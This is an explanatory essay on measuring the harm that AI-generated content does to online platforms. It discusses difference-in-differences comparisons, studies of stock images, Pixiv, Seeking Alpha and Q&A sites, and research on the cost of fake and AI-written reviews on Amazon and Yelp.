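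The alternative is to ask people. Search researchers often pay raters to judge whether a page is relevant to a search, but Bevendorff and colleagues warn that relevance is a weak proxy for usefulness, and that publishers widen the gap between the two when they optimize for relevance. A thin page about lentil soup can be relevant to a search for lentil soup without being useful. General surveys measure attitudes but don't assess particular searches. For example, in a Pew survey that Axios cites, 20% of users called AI summaries in search extremely or very useful and 6% trusted them a lot.

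Outsiders can get closer to what readers experience by recruiting people, giving them a real task such as finding a soup to cook that week, and recording how long they take and whether they give up. They should ask how useful a recipe is both when people choose it and after they cook it, because a generated Christmas cake recipe can look fine on the screen but burn the cake.

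## Finding a comparison: what would have happened without the generated content

Searches can get slower for reasons unrelated to generated pages, such as a bad redesign of the results page or more demanding cooks visiting before Christmas. Difference-in-differences corrects for such causes by comparing the site with a similar one that never allowed generated pages.

Suppose the invented recipe site, with its million searches a month, suffers a milder flood than the one that cost nine seconds.

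| Average search time | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site with generated pages | 40 s | 50 s | +10 s |
| Comparable site that barred them | 40 s | 46 s | +6 s |

The estimate is the first change minus the second:

$$(50-40)-(46-40)=4$$

Four seconds on each of a million searches is about 1,111 hours a month, or $22,200 at $20 an hour. Someone who looked only at the first site would have blamed the pages for all ten seconds, or about $55,600. (How to divide the $22,200 among the AI models that wrote the pages is a separate problem.)

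### The assumption behind the four seconds

The comparison assumes that searches on both sites would have slowed equally without the generated content. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. The two sites don't have to start with the same search time, so a site where searches take 55 seconds could serve as the comparison.

Nobody can directly check the assumption that the two sites would have moved together without the generated pages, but an investigator can check whether they did so before the pages arrived. If the gap between them stayed within a second for a year and opened only when the pages arrived, the assumption would be plausible. If the first site had already been losing half a second a month relative to the other, eight more months of the same drift would explain the whole four seconds.

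A placebo test repeats the calculation on older data, as if the flood had begun six months earlier, and the answer should be about zero. Another test uses searches that the flood can't have affected. If the uploader posted only soup and bread recipes, searches for roast lamb should not have slowed. If they also slowed by three seconds more than on the comparison site, something else went wrong with the first site, and only one second of the estimated slowdown can be attributed to the generated pages.

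Two sites can pass all these tests and still diverge later, so it helps to know how much a small error would matter. Each second of the gap between the sites is worth about $5,600 a month here. If that gap previously varied by a second in either direction, the loss could be between $16,700 and $27,800 a month.

Comparing only two sites is also weak because any one-off event at either site, such as a redesigned results page, looks like an effect of the generated content. A million searches don't help if they all went through the same redesigned page. The better studies therefore compare hundreds of markets or hundreds of thousands of people.

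### A marketplace that let AI images in

Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied one of the largest platforms selling stock images. The platform announced in December 2022 that it would accept AI images and began accepting them six months later. It excluded them from "editorial" images, which show real brands or illustrate the news, because of copyright concerns. Goldberg and Lam could then compare 1,445 search keywords such as "tennis ball", where AI images could enter, with 395 brand keywords such as "Starbucks", where they couldn't.

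The setting has two other advantages. Sellers must label AI images, and the platform suspends those it catches lying, so the researchers didn't need an AI detector. The platform also charges the same price for nearly every image, so any loss to photographers has to show up as fewer images sold.

Goldberg and Lam estimated this equation:

$$Y_{mt}=\beta_1 E_t T_m+\beta_2 L_t T_m+\mu_m+\tau_t+\varepsilon_{mt}$$

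$Y_{mt}$ is an outcome for keyword $m$ in month $t$, such as the logarithm of the number of new images. $T_m$ is 1 for keywords open to AI images and 0 for brand keywords. $E_t$ is 1 in the six months after the announcement, and $L_t$ is 1 in the months after that. $\mu_m$ accounts for permanent differences between keywords, $\tau_t$ accounts for changes that affected all keywords in a given month, and $\varepsilon_{mt}$ is the remaining error. $\beta_2$ plays the same role as the four seconds on the recipe site.

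Because the outcome is a logarithm, the coefficients need converting to percentage changes. For new images, $\beta_2$ is 0.786, so output rose by a factor of $e^{0.786}$, or 2.19, which is an increase of 119%. The paper's introduction gives 78%, which treats the coefficient as a percentage. The same mistake turns a 48% rise in sales into 39%, and both of the lower figures have circulated widely.

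Goldberg has since revised the estimates. The table compares the 2025 coefficients, converted to percentages, with those in the abstract of Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*.

| Effect of admitting AI images | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| All new images | +119% | +136% |
| Human-made new images | −20% | −15% |
| Active artists | +89% | +47% |
| All sales | +48% | +82% |
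| Sales of human-made images | −32% | −28% |

All the signs agree, but some of the effect sizes changed a lot, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages. In the 2026 figures, there were 236 images for every 100 that would otherwise have appeared, and about 85 of the 236 were human-made. There were 182 sales for every 100 that would otherwise have happened, and about 72 of the 182 were of human-made images. These numbers are rough because the percentages are averages over many keywords. Sales of human-made images fell further than their number did, so the average new one sold about 15% less often, which diluted the sellers' earnings. Total sales rose, though, which is hard to explain if the AI images had made the marketplace unusable for buyers.

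The gain to buyers depends on how different the new images are from one another, since a thousand similar AI images of tennis balls may give a picture editor little more choice than ten. In 2025 Goldberg and Lam stressed that AI images had added variety. The 2026 abstract describes AI images as heavily concentrated in a few kinds, which may limit their value, while human artists moved into niches.

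The timing is harder to explain by dilution alone. In the six months between the announcement and the first AI images, output of human-made images had already fallen by about 14%, compared with 20% afterwards, so roughly two-thirds of the fall came before any AI images appeared. Some photographers may have left in protest or decided that there was no point in building a portfolio. The decision to admit AI images may well have caused those departures, but dividing the whole loss by the number of AI images would give a misleading figure for the harm each image did.

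The brand keywords are also an odd comparison group because 82% of their new images sold before the change, compared with 24% for the other keywords. Goldberg and Lam found similar trends in the two groups before the announcement, and got largely consistent results when they matched keywords in other ways. Still, a market where most new images sell may react differently to a recession or a change in the search ranking.

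### Illustrators and comic artists on Pixiv

Pixiv is the largest site for art in the style of Japanese comics and animation. On 3 October 2022, Anlatan launched the NovelAI image generator, which was unusually good at this style. By November, AI images made up about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4% of new comics. The generator drew the same character slightly differently each time, which matters little in a single picture but is a serious flaw in a comic.

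In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) used this difference to compare about 675,000 illustrators with 60,000 comic artists, all of whom had posted before the launch. They made the comparison within each franchise, so that a burst of interest in Naruto, for instance, would not look like an effect of AI. The two groups' output had moved together in the months before the launch. Afterwards, the illustrators posted 10.1% less than expected from the comic artists' output.

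| Illustrators | Change in monthly posts |
|---|---|
| All | −10.1% |
| Those who mostly link to paid work | −14.3% |
| Others | −9.4% |
| Most productive 1% | about −15% |
| Less productive half | about +7% |

The rise among the less productive half suggests that some may have used AI for sketches or details, though Kim and colleagues call this speculative. Earlier studies of prominent artists on other sites found declines of 21% to 38%. Sampling famous artists therefore probably exaggerates the average effect on artists, though famous artists may matter most to viewers.

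Kim and colleagues also have data on when viewers bookmarked each picture. New bookmarks per illustration fell by about 30% relative to comics. Bookmarks measure dilution more directly than the number of posts does, because artists on Pixiv use attention to sell subscriptions and commissions.

They then checked whether the losses were larger in franchises with more AI art. For each franchise, they divided the monthly number of AI illustrations after the launch by the monthly number of all illustrations before it. A ratio of 0.5 rather than 0.1 goes with a further fall of about 38% in bookmarks per illustration and about 6% in posts. The result for bookmarks is statistically strong, but the one for posts is weak. If illustrators had been losing interest in Pixiv that autumn for other reasons, that would not explain why bookmarks fell more in franchises with more AI images.

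The 10.1% fall in output probably leaves out the loss from artists who quit for good, because the data include each artist only from their first post to their last. An illustrator who posted for the last time in November 2022 disappears from the data in December, instead of counting as posting nothing. If illustrators quit for good more often than comic artists did, the true fall was larger.

### Worse articles and a better-informed market

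A study by Mark Bradshaw, Chenyang Ma, Benjamin Yost and Yuan Zou covers about 76,000 articles from Seeking Alpha, a website where investors write about shares. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Content Problem*, which summarises the study, the proportion written with AI help rose from about 1.6% to 13.5% after ChatGPT's release. In 2023 the site began to treat AI use as plagiarism, and the proportion fell steeply. A rise followed by a fall is better evidence than a rise alone, since few other causes would have started with ChatGPT's release and ended with the ban.

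The AI articles were worse by most of the study's measures. In the ten minutes after publication, trading in the share an article covered rose by 15.6% for human-written articles and by 8.0% for AI articles. AI articles also drew fewer comments, and editors picked them less often. AI articles by people who had written for the site for at least 18 months moved the market more than those by newcomers who joined just after ChatGPT came out.

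If AI articles make up 13.5% of the total, the mix shift alone lowers the average trading response from 15.6% to about 14.6%, even if every human article does as well as before. To show dilution, a researcher would have to find that human articles got a smaller response during the flood than they would have without it. The gap between the responses to human articles (15.6%) and AI articles (8.0%) can't show this, because it compares two kinds of article, not two periods.

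During the peak of AI use, the share of firms that Seeking Alpha's writers covered rose from about 40% to 47%. Many of the newly covered firms were small and had attracted no research before. The study also found that liquidity, the ease of buying or selling a stock without moving its price, rose by 5% to 6%, and that prices reflected news faster.

The number of articles alone can't explain the gain. Writers who adopted AI published 33.1% more than those who didn't. Even if AI caused that whole difference, a writer who switched to it completely would publish about four articles in place of three, each with about half the effect on trading, so their total effect would be about a third smaller. The switch helps readers only if the extra articles cover subjects that had no coverage before. A mediocre article is useful if nobody else covers the company, but not if it is the fortieth about Apple.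 Consistent with this, Goldberg and Lam found that sales of images grew proportionally more in small, specialised markets than in large ones.

The average article therefore got worse while the market became better informed. AI may not have caused all of the improvement, because writers choose which firms to cover. They may turn to a neglected firm just as other investors start to notice it, and its shares would then have become easier to trade anyway.

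Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance*, give some independent support. They used GPTZero to estimate how likely each article was to be AI-written, and the average estimate peaked at 13.7% in late 2023. Seeking Alpha's writers were 22% more likely to use AI when they covered a firm for the first time in six months. Returns were higher in the week after an optimistic AI article, by about 0.35 percentage points for a very bullish one, and this increase did not later reverse. The gap between buying and selling prices, a common measure of liquidity, also narrowed over the five days after an AI article. Hirshleifer and colleagues describe these results as associations, not proven effects.

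They found a very different pattern on WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum known for risky trades. Use of AI there rose after surges of buying by amateur investors. AI posts were followed by more volatile prices and 44% higher odds of a lottery-like jump in the share price within a week. Seeking Alpha has more than 60 editors who review every article before publication, while WallStreetBets has no such review. The two sites also attract different readers, so the comparison can't show that the editors caused the difference. If they did, part of the benefit on Seeking Alpha came from the editors' time, which the liquidity figure doesn't count.

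### Spillovers into the comparison group

All these designs assume that the comparison group behaved as it would have without the generated content. But people move from one source to another, often because of that content.

Suppose some good food writers leave the flooded recipe site for the one that bars generated pages. Searches there then take 46 seconds on average instead of the 47 they would otherwise have taken. The flood has therefore lengthened searches by three seconds on the first site and shortened them by one on the second. If both sites have a million searches a month, the net loss is two million seconds, but the calculation gives four million because the writers moved.

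A ban that leaks has the opposite effect. If enough generated pages get past the comparison site's moderators to add one second to its search time, that time would have been 45 seconds without them, and the true effect on the first site is five seconds.

In Goldberg and Lam's study, photographers could move from markets that AI images could enter, such as tennis balls, to brand keywords that they couldn't, such as Starbucks cups. This would make the estimated effect too large. If human-made output fell by 10% in the open markets and rose by 10% in the closed ones, the estimated fall would be about 18%, even though total human output wouldn't have changed if the two groups were equally large. Goldberg and Lam tried to limit this problem with another comparison that gave more weight to brand keywords whose images looked least like those in the open markets, and the results were largely the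 same. Comparisons between genres of books have the same problem if novelists switch genres.

On Pixiv, the illustrators and the comparison group of comic artists overlap more visibly. Illustrations made up more than 40% of the earlier work of about 21% of those whom Kim and colleagues classify as comic artists. Some of the comparison group was therefore exposed to the influx of AI illustrations, which would make the estimated effect too small. Viewers could make it too large, since someone who tires of scrolling past AI illustrations might bookmark more comics. Kim and colleagues also found that the illustrators most exposed to AI began to draw characters from more franchises and to avoid tags that AI users favoured, which spreads the effect to franchises that had little AI art.

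Movement between platforms is harder to see, because a researcher usually has data from only one. Fu (2026), in *Generative AI Platform Stances and Content Creator Behavior*, studied two Chinese art platforms that responded to AI in opposite ways. Creators became less active on Lofter after it launched an AI image generator. Activity rose, at least for a while, on Graffiti Kingdom, which barred AI art. Creators who used several platforms cut back more on Lofter than others did. Some of them may have posted elsewhere instead, so part of Lofter's decline may not be a loss to the public. A researcher who used Graffiti Kingdom as the comparison group for Lofter could count such a move twice, as a loss on Lofter and a gain on Graffiti Kingdom.

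### Other causes that arrive at the same time

Generated pages spread at the same time as AI answers that keep people from visiting websites. These answers can raise the average search time on a recipe site even if no individual search takes longer. Suppose half of the site's searches are quick ones that take 20 seconds, such as how long to boil an egg, and half take 60 seconds, for an average of 40. If two-fifths of the quick searchers now get their answer from a summary on Google, the average of the remaining searches is 45 seconds. A comparison site would correct for this only if it lost the same share of quick searches. A site that relied less on Google for its visitors would lose fewer, and the difference would be wrongly attributed to the generated pages on the first site.

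The remedy is to compare the same types of search, for example by timing only searches for dinner recipes on both sites, or by weighting each type by its share of searches before the surge in generated content. Data on which searches trigger an AI summary would also help, because an effect that appears only on those searches is probably due to the summary.

A similar problem arises with stock images, because buyers could stop licensing pictures and generate their own. Goldberg and Lam think this mattered little on the platform they studied, because buyers pay it mainly for reliable rights, and total sales rose. On a platform where sales fell, it would be hard to tell from sales figures alone whether buyers had left because generated images cluttered the site or because they no longer needed to license pictures.

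The comparison site's reason for banning generated pages can also bias the estimate. Suppose its searches were already getting slower from an unrelated cause that would have continued. Part of its six-second rise would then come from that cause, so the flooded site would have slowed by less than six seconds without the generated pages, and the four-second estimate would be too low. If the comparison site instead imposed the ban after one unusually bad month, its searches would probably have recovered somewhat anyway, and the estimate would be too high.

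Rule changes can also cut a study short. Kim and colleagues ended their study period in March 2023 because in May Pixiv limited large-scale uploads and changed how viewers could filter AI work. Their results therefore cover only the first six months after the launch, which is too short a time to see whether fewer young people take up illustration.

When no single site is a good match, researchers sometimes build a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of unaffected sites whose past closely follows that of the affected one. Wang and Zheng (2024), in *Can Banning AI-generated Content Save User-Generated Q&A Platforms?*, used a version of this method to study a question-and-answer site that banned AI answers. After the ban, with fewer and worse answers available, people also asked fewer questions, particularly good ones. A synthetic control doesn't remove the problem of motive, because a platform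 that was about to decline for its own reasons can have the same past as a mixture of platforms that weren't.

The most convincing comparisons use changes that no platform chose, such as Italy's unexpected ban on ChatGPT. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, found that financial analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts who covered the same firms. The timing of the ban had nothing to do with falling quality on any website. The result agrees with the Seeking Alpha finding that AI help leads to wider coverage. Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, similarly used the leak of an image model. On a Chinese platform for art commissions, prices fell by 64% and orders rose by 121% after the leak. Prices there could move, unlike on Goldberg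 and Lam's platform, so buyers probably gained more and artists lost income on each order.

### What an experiment would have to randomise

A platform could avoid most of these problems by running a randomized experiment. The easiest one, hiding generated items from a random 1% of users, would measure how much time those users save and what they buy, but it would miss slower effects.

For every 236 new images the stock-image platform got, 85 were human-made. Without AI images, it would have had 100. If an experiment hid the AI images from 1% of users, those users would see only the 85. The 15 images that photographers never took would still be missing, because photographers responded to what the other 99% of users saw and bought. The experiment would therefore compare 236 images with 85 instead of 100, which makes the platform without AI images look worse than it would have been.

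The experiment can't measure the effect on trust, for a similar reason. People who have learned to doubt the site's recipes won't start trusting them because someone has quietly removed the bad ones. Telling them about the filter would change their behaviour, but the experiment would then partly measure the effect of the announcement. A few weeks may also be too short for anybody to notice that the recipes have improved.

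To capture entry, the platform has to randomise whole markets, so that producers and users face the same conditions. The recipe site could choose half of its 400 categories at random, close them to generated pages for a year or two, and announce the change. Food writers could then decide whether a category such as Ethiopian stews was worth their time again. The site would compare the two halves on new human-written recipes, writers' income and the time cooks take to find something. Randomising groups of categories that share many writers would be better still, because a writer who moves from an open category to a closed one causes the same double counting as before.

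The site could measure that movement by dividing its categories into regions and randomly choosing regions where none, half or all of the categories admit generated pages. If protected categories gained more writers in regions where half the categories were open than in regions where none were, the extra writers probably came from the open categories in the same region. A platform that is going to admit generated content anyway could randomise the order in which categories open, which would require little beyond waiting longer to open some of them. Pixiv could have randomised the order in which franchises received the separate pages for human and AI work that Kim and colleagues suggest.

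Even this wouldn't isolate the effect on trust, because a cook who has followed a bad generated bread recipe may also distrust the site's soup recipes. The platform would have to randomise units that readers rarely move between, such as language editions or countries. A recipe site might have twenty of those, and with ten in each group, only a large effect would stand out from the ordinary differences between them.

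## Measuring buyers' losses: fake and generated reviews

A good comparison can show that junk in a shared source of information changes what people buy, but it doesn't show how much they lose as a result. Researchers have made the most progress on measuring these losses for online reviews, because shoppers use reviews to decide what to buy and some sellers buy fake ones in Facebook groups that researchers can observe. However, nearly all the evidence on losses predates ChatGPT, so it measures the harm from fake reviews in general and doesn't show how much AI has added.

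A fake review misrepresents the reviewer's experience. The reviewer may have taken a reward for giving five stars, may never have used the product, or may not exist. A generated review is one that an AI model wrote, and it may report a real buyer's honest opinion. A review can be fake, generated, both or neither, though people often count the two as one thing.

| | A person wrote it | An AI model wrote it |
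|---|---|---|
| Honest account of a real experience | A buyer describes how the vacuum cleaner copes with dog hair | The same buyer gives a chatbot a few notes and posts the result |
| No honest experience behind it | A stranger gets a free vacuum cleaner in return for five stars | A seller asks a chatbot for fifty reviews by invented customers |

Both reviews in the lower row mislead buyers. Praise that leads a shopper to buy a bad vacuum cleaner does the same harm whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. The honest generated review does little direct harm, and may help if the buyer would otherwise have written nothing. It does harm if the chatbot turns "the strap broke in March" into general approval, or if readers who notice the generated style start to doubt the honest reviews around it.

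The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, distinguishes fake reviews from genuine ones but largely ignores whether a person or an AI wrote them. Its rule on reviews took effect on 21 October 2024 and lets courts impose civil penalties for knowing violations, according to FTC staff guidance. The rule forbids reviews that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or what their experience was. The FTC press release gives "AI-generated fake reviews" as an example of reviews by people who don't exist. Under the *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials*, businesses also may not buy or sell fake reviews, pay for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, or let certain insiders post reviews without saying who they are.

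A buyer who asks a chatbot to word an honest review therefore doesn't break this rule. Max Spero, of the detector company Pangram, overstates the law in *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated* (Spero, 2025) when he calls AI-generated reviews illegal under US federal law. Penalties can reach almost $52,000 per violation, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*. The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025), a standard letter to businesses, gives recipients five business days to name the person responsible for compliance and describe what they will do.

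### A shop resembling Amazon

Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, ran the first experiment to put a money value on the harm fake reviews do to buyers. The British consumer organisation Which? funded it. In February 2020, 10,000 UK adults visited a website built to look like Amazon, where each chose headphones, a dash-cam or a cordless vacuum cleaner from a page of five at the same price. Which? had tested the products and rated one of the five a "Best Buy" and one a "Don't Buy", but participants didn't see those ratings. Some participants received the product they chose, so they had a reason to choose well.

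One group saw only genuine reviews. The others saw various kinds of fake praise for the Don't Buy product, and one of these groups also saw a warning banner.

| What participants saw | Chose the Don't Buy | Chose the Best Buy | Average value of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine reviews only | 10.5% | 28.3% | £58.85 |
| Inflated star rating | 16.3% | 26.7% | £56.08 |
| Inflated stars and fake written reviews | 23.1% | 23.1% | £51.70 |
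| Inflated stars and clumsy fake written reviews | 21.5% | 24.0% | £52.67 |
| Inflated stars, fake reviews and a platform endorsement | 24.8% | 24.7% | £51.69 |
| All of the previous row, plus a warning | 18.9% | 23.9% | £54.70 |

The last column comes from a separate survey, in which Akesson and colleagues showed another 1,000 people full information on the same products, including the Which? test scores, and asked the most they would pay for each. They then drew a price at random. Participants who had won a lottery got the product if their stated value was above that price and kept the money if it was below, so nobody could gain by exaggerating. On average, people valued the best headphones at £25.78 and the worst at £6.49. Both cost the same in the shop, so a shopper whom fake reviews steer from the best pair to the worst loses £19.29. For vacuum cleaners the loss is about £95.

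Akesson and colleagues used age, income and other characteristics to predict what each person in the experiment would have paid for their chosen product if they had known the facts. Inflated stars and fake text together lowered that value by £7.16, or 12% of the £58.85 in the group with genuine reviews. This matches their published estimate of a $0.12 loss for each dollar spent. Allowing only for sampling error, the true loss could be between about 7 and 18 cents.

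The clumsy fakes worked almost as well as the ordinary ones. Some described face cream on a vacuum cleaner's page, and in others the reviewer admitted that the seller had offered money. If shoppers fall for those, more convincing reviews written by a chatbot may each do little extra damage. AI could still increase the total damage by making fakes more numerous.

The short lesson was a banner at the top of the page, warning that some reviews were fake and giving tips for spotting them. It raised the average value of people's choices by £3.01, and Akesson and colleagues estimate that it cut the loss by 44%. The estimate is imprecise, and the true reduction could be anywhere from close to zero to most of the loss. The banner moved people from the worst product to the middling ones but didn't help them find the best. Participants who already distrusted reviews also lost less, about 8 cents per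 dollar compared with 13 for those who trusted them. Frequent Amazon users lost more than occasional ones, perhaps because they shopped faster and relied more on the ratings.

### Misinformation and mistrust on Amazon

Some distrust can protect shoppers from bad products, but too much may keep them from good ones. The experiment couldn't measure the second effect, because participants had to choose something and sellers couldn't change their prices. Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025) estimated both effects for Amazon in *Misinformation and Mistrust*. Most of the detailed figures are in their 2024 draft of the paper.

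Sellers recruit fake reviewers in private Facebook groups. A member buys the product on Amazon and leaves a five-star review, and the seller refunds the price through PayPal, sometimes adding $5 to $10. Because the purchase is real, Amazon marks the review as a "verified purchase". Research assistants watched the groups and recorded about 1,500 products whose sellers were recruiting between October 2019 and June 2020. The researchers then tracked the prices, ratings and search positions of these products and their closest competitors, and estimated sales from changes in stock.

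To identify individual fake reviews, the researchers looked for people who had given five stars to several products whose sellers bought reviews. These people wrote about 47% of the five-star reviews on the manipulated products the researchers had observed, and 0.6% of the reviews on honest ones. Excluding these reviews, the average manipulated product satisfied 41% of its reviewers, compared with 64% for the average honest product.

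In July 2023, Gandhi and colleagues showed 401 people real Amazon product pages and asked how likely it was that each product's seller had bought fake reviews. A respondent who answered 40% earned 40 cents if the seller had, and 60 cents if not. The average answer was 42% for products with bought reviews and 39% for the others, so people could hardly tell them apart. In a later survey, another 100 people could also read the reviews, and did no better.

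The payment scheme is flawed because respondents can always maximize their expected earnings by answering 0% or 100%, even if they believe something in between. Someone who thinks the chance is 40% expects to earn 52 cents by saying so, but 60 cents by answering zero. Most people evidently didn't exploit this, but the flaw makes their answers a less reliable measure of belief. When the researchers showed some of them an Amazon gift card, a product that doesn't need fake reviews to sell, the average answer was still 11%.

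The beliefs matter because shoppers discount a rating that they suspect. In the simplest version of the model, the quality that a shopper expects from a product with rating $R$ is

$$E[q\mid R] = P(F\mid R)\,E[q\mid R,F] + \bigl(1-P(F\mid R)\bigr)R$$

Here $q$ is the product's true quality, $F$ means that its seller bought fake reviews, and $P(F\mid R)$ is the probability the shopper assigns to $F$ given the rating $R$. Suppose a product has a rating of 0.9 out of 1. If the shopper thinks there is a 40% chance that the reviews include fakes, and would expect a quality of 0.6 from a faked product with that rating, the expected quality is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.78. The shopper expects the same 0.78 from an honest product with that rating, even if its true quality is 0.9.

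Gandhi and colleagues put these beliefs into a model of demand and simulated four versions of the market. In the baseline, there are no fake reviews and shoppers trust ratings completely. In the second, fakes exist but shoppers still trust ratings, which isolates the effect of misinformation. In the third, there are no fakes but shoppers distrust ratings as much as the survey respondents did, which isolates the effect of mistrust. The fourth, like the real market, has both fakes and mistrust. The table gives the changes from the baseline after sellers have adjusted their prices, calculated from the 2024 draft's results.

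| | Misinformation only | Mistrust only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers' surplus | −0.8% | +0.15% | −0.7% |
| Honest sellers' profits | −3.2% | −1.7% | −4.9% |
| Profits of sellers who buy reviews | +30% | −3.5% | +28% |
| Amazon's revenue | +0.7% | −1.7% | −1.0% |

With prices held fixed, misinformation costs the average buyer about $0.16 and mistrust about $0.01. Mistrust causes many wrong choices, but in most of them the shopper picks something only slightly worse. Once sellers can change their prices, mistrust leaves buyers $0.03 better off, because sellers who can't stand out by their ratings have to compete on price. The 2025 version states more cautiously that price competition largely offsets the harm from mistrust.

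The 2024 draft gives a combined loss from both effects of $0.24 per buyer in one place and $0.15 in another. The smaller number fits the simulation results. The two losses are 1% and 0.6% of the median product price of about $24.

The mistrust column isolates dilution better than any other measurement so far. No single seller's fake reviews noticeably change how much shoppers trust ratings in general, but the combined mistrust makes every honest rating less useful, even in product categories where nobody buys fakes. Misinformation is different, because a shopper who regrets buying a vacuum cleaner can in principle trace the mistake to that product's fake reviews.

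Measured this way, dilution cost buyers almost nothing, and honest sellers bore most of the harm. In Gandhi and colleagues' simulated markets, honest sellers lost about $4.3 million in profit, roughly a third of it because of mistrust. Sellers who bought reviews gained $3.7 million, and buyers lost $1.1 million. The 2025 version has a similar pattern. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, sellers who bought reviews sold 27.2% more units on average, and honest sellers sold 4.4% fewer.

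The model probably understates the long-run harm because it keeps the same sellers in the market, whereas the lemons argument predicts that good sellers will leave. A 1.7% fall in profits may be too small to drive many sellers out, but nobody knows how much more distrust generated reviews will cause.

According to the text of the 2024 draft, fake reviews raise Amazon's revenue slightly, but its simulation results show a fall of about 1%. In the 2025 version, Gandhi and colleagues conclude that fake reviews ultimately harm the platform. In all versions, they find that Amazon has only a weak incentive to remove them. If Amazon removed every fake without telling anyone, shoppers would still distrust ratings and Amazon would earn the least, as in the mistrust column. It would earn the most in the misinformation column, where there are many fakes and shoppers believe them. They conclude that Amazon's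 most profitable policy would be to advertise strict enforcement and remove only as many fakes as it takes to be believed.

### Why the 12 cents can't be multiplied

The loss of $0.12 per dollar may not hold for everything people buy online. Amazon says that reviews influence nearly $4 trillion of consumer spending a year worldwide. Losses on that spending would be $480 billion at $0.12 per dollar, but $24 billion to $40 billion at the 0.6% to 1% from the Amazon simulation.

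The estimates differ so much because they describe different situations. In the experiment, fake stars and text steered an extra 12.6% of shoppers to the worst product. In the simulation, fake reviews moved only about 3% of all purchases to the sellers who bought the reviews. Participants in the experiment also lost more per mistake, about £57 for each extra person who chose the worst product, which was nearly as much as an average product was worth to them, while buyers on Amazon lost about $6 for each extra unit the manipulators sold.

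Akesson and colleagues had good reasons for their design, but several of its features raise the loss. Everyone in the fake-review groups saw a product with fake reviews, and it was one that Which? warned against. All the products cost the same, whereas bad products are often cheaper than good ones. Participants couldn't decide to buy nothing, look in another shop or send the product back. The experiment used three kinds of product for which Which? had caught sellers faking reviews. The 12 cents is best understood as the loss when a shopper has to choose from a page where one product in five is bad and heavily promoted with fake reviews. If only one purchase in ten happened under those conditions, and fakes did no harm elsewhere, the average loss would be 1.2 cents.

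Even 0.6% may be too high an estimate for online shopping as a whole, because Gandhi and colleagues built their markets around products that were buying fake reviews. But the figure leaves out other losses, such as injuries from dangerous products.

News reports have also overstated what the figure shows. Axios' *Fake online reviews lead shoppers to overpay, new study says* (2022) reports that shoppers overpaid by about 12% when fake reviews were present, but everyone in the experiment faced the same prices, and the people who stated what they would pay had seen accurate information. Global totals are no more reliable. According to Scripps News, the Transparency Company, a firm that sells review-fraud detection, estimated more than $300 billion in harm to consumers and $2,385 a year for the average US household. That total is about twice the one in the World Economic Forum's *Fake online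 reviews cost $152 billion a year* (2021). Even at 12 cents per dollar, a household would have to spend nearly $20,000 a year under the experiment's conditions to lose $2,385.

### How readers treat reviews written with AI

None of these measures of loss covers reviews that honest buyers write with a chatbot. Knight, Bart and Yang (2025), in *Generative AI and the Perceived Quality of User-Generated Content*, collected about 79,000 Yelp reviews of San Francisco restaurants and 125,000 Amazon reviews of camera equipment. They flagged AI text with a detector called ZeroGPT and counted how many readers had marked each review as useful or helpful.

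Flagged reviews written after ChatGPT's release received fewer such votes, by about 10% to 17% of a standard deviation. People who write poor reviews might be more likely to use AI, so Knight and colleagues also compared the same Yelp reviewers before and after the release. Reviewers whose share of flagged reviews rose received fewer votes. The effect disappeared among reviewers with Yelp's "Elite" badge, which the company awards after checking the quality and quantity of their reviews.

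Readers may have disliked the text itself or the thought that AI had written it. To separate the two, Knight and colleagues took 25 Yelp reviews that ZeroGPT had not flagged and had ChatGPT rewrite them. They then showed 292 people either the originals or the rewrites, labeled, sometimes falsely, as written by a customer or by ChatGPT. When the label named the customer, people rated the originals and the rewrites about equally. When it named ChatGPT, ratings fell for both, but most for the originals, which lost about 2.5 points out of 7 for authenticity and 1.3 for helpfulness.

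In a second experiment, a note that the review was based on a "verified in-person experience" removed almost all of the penalty. Readers apparently objected more to the possibility that nobody had eaten the meal than to the use of a chatbot. However, the main analysis excluded people who saw the note but didn't believe it, so it overstates how well verification would work on a real site. In the first experiment, ChatGPT reworded real reviews, so the result doesn't apply to reviews it invents.

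If readers can't reliably recognise AI text, the penalty will fall partly on honest people who happen to write like a chatbot. This is a second way generated text could dilute a pool of reviews, and it would occur even if every generated review were honest. Nobody has estimated its cost in money.

### How many reviews are fake, and how many are generated

The best recent estimate for generated reviews is Spero's. In July 2025 Pangram ran its detector on 30,000 front-page reviews of 500 Amazon best-sellers and flagged 909 (3%) as generated. Pangram sells the detector, which gives it a reason to report a high share, but 3% is not alarming. The sample covers only popular products and the reviews that Amazon shows first, so the figure is closer to the share among reviews that shoppers see than the share among all reviews. The share among new reviews could be quite different.

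Knight and colleagues report roughly similar figures. ZeroGPT flagged about 3% of Amazon camera reviews before ChatGPT's release, when nearly all the flags must have been mistakes, and about 6% by the summer of 2023. After the usual correction for detector errors, the true share that summer would be about 4% if ZeroGPT catches 80% of AI reviews, or about 6% if it catches half. On Yelp, the flagged share rose only from about 1.5% to 2.3%.

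Fake reviews seem to be several times as common. In *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns*, Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues (2026) used only public data to look for groups of reviewers who repeatedly reviewed the same products. They estimate that about one in eight verified-purchase five-star reviews on Amazon in 2023 belonged to such a recruitment network. Their method recovered 92% of the recruited reviewers that researchers had identified independently, though some honest reviews must also fall inside the networks. Which?'s *Tackling Fake and Misleading Reviews* cites UK government research that found about one in seven reviews in popular product categories to be fake. The Transparency Company's 14% is close to that, but it also includes "highly suspicious" reviews.

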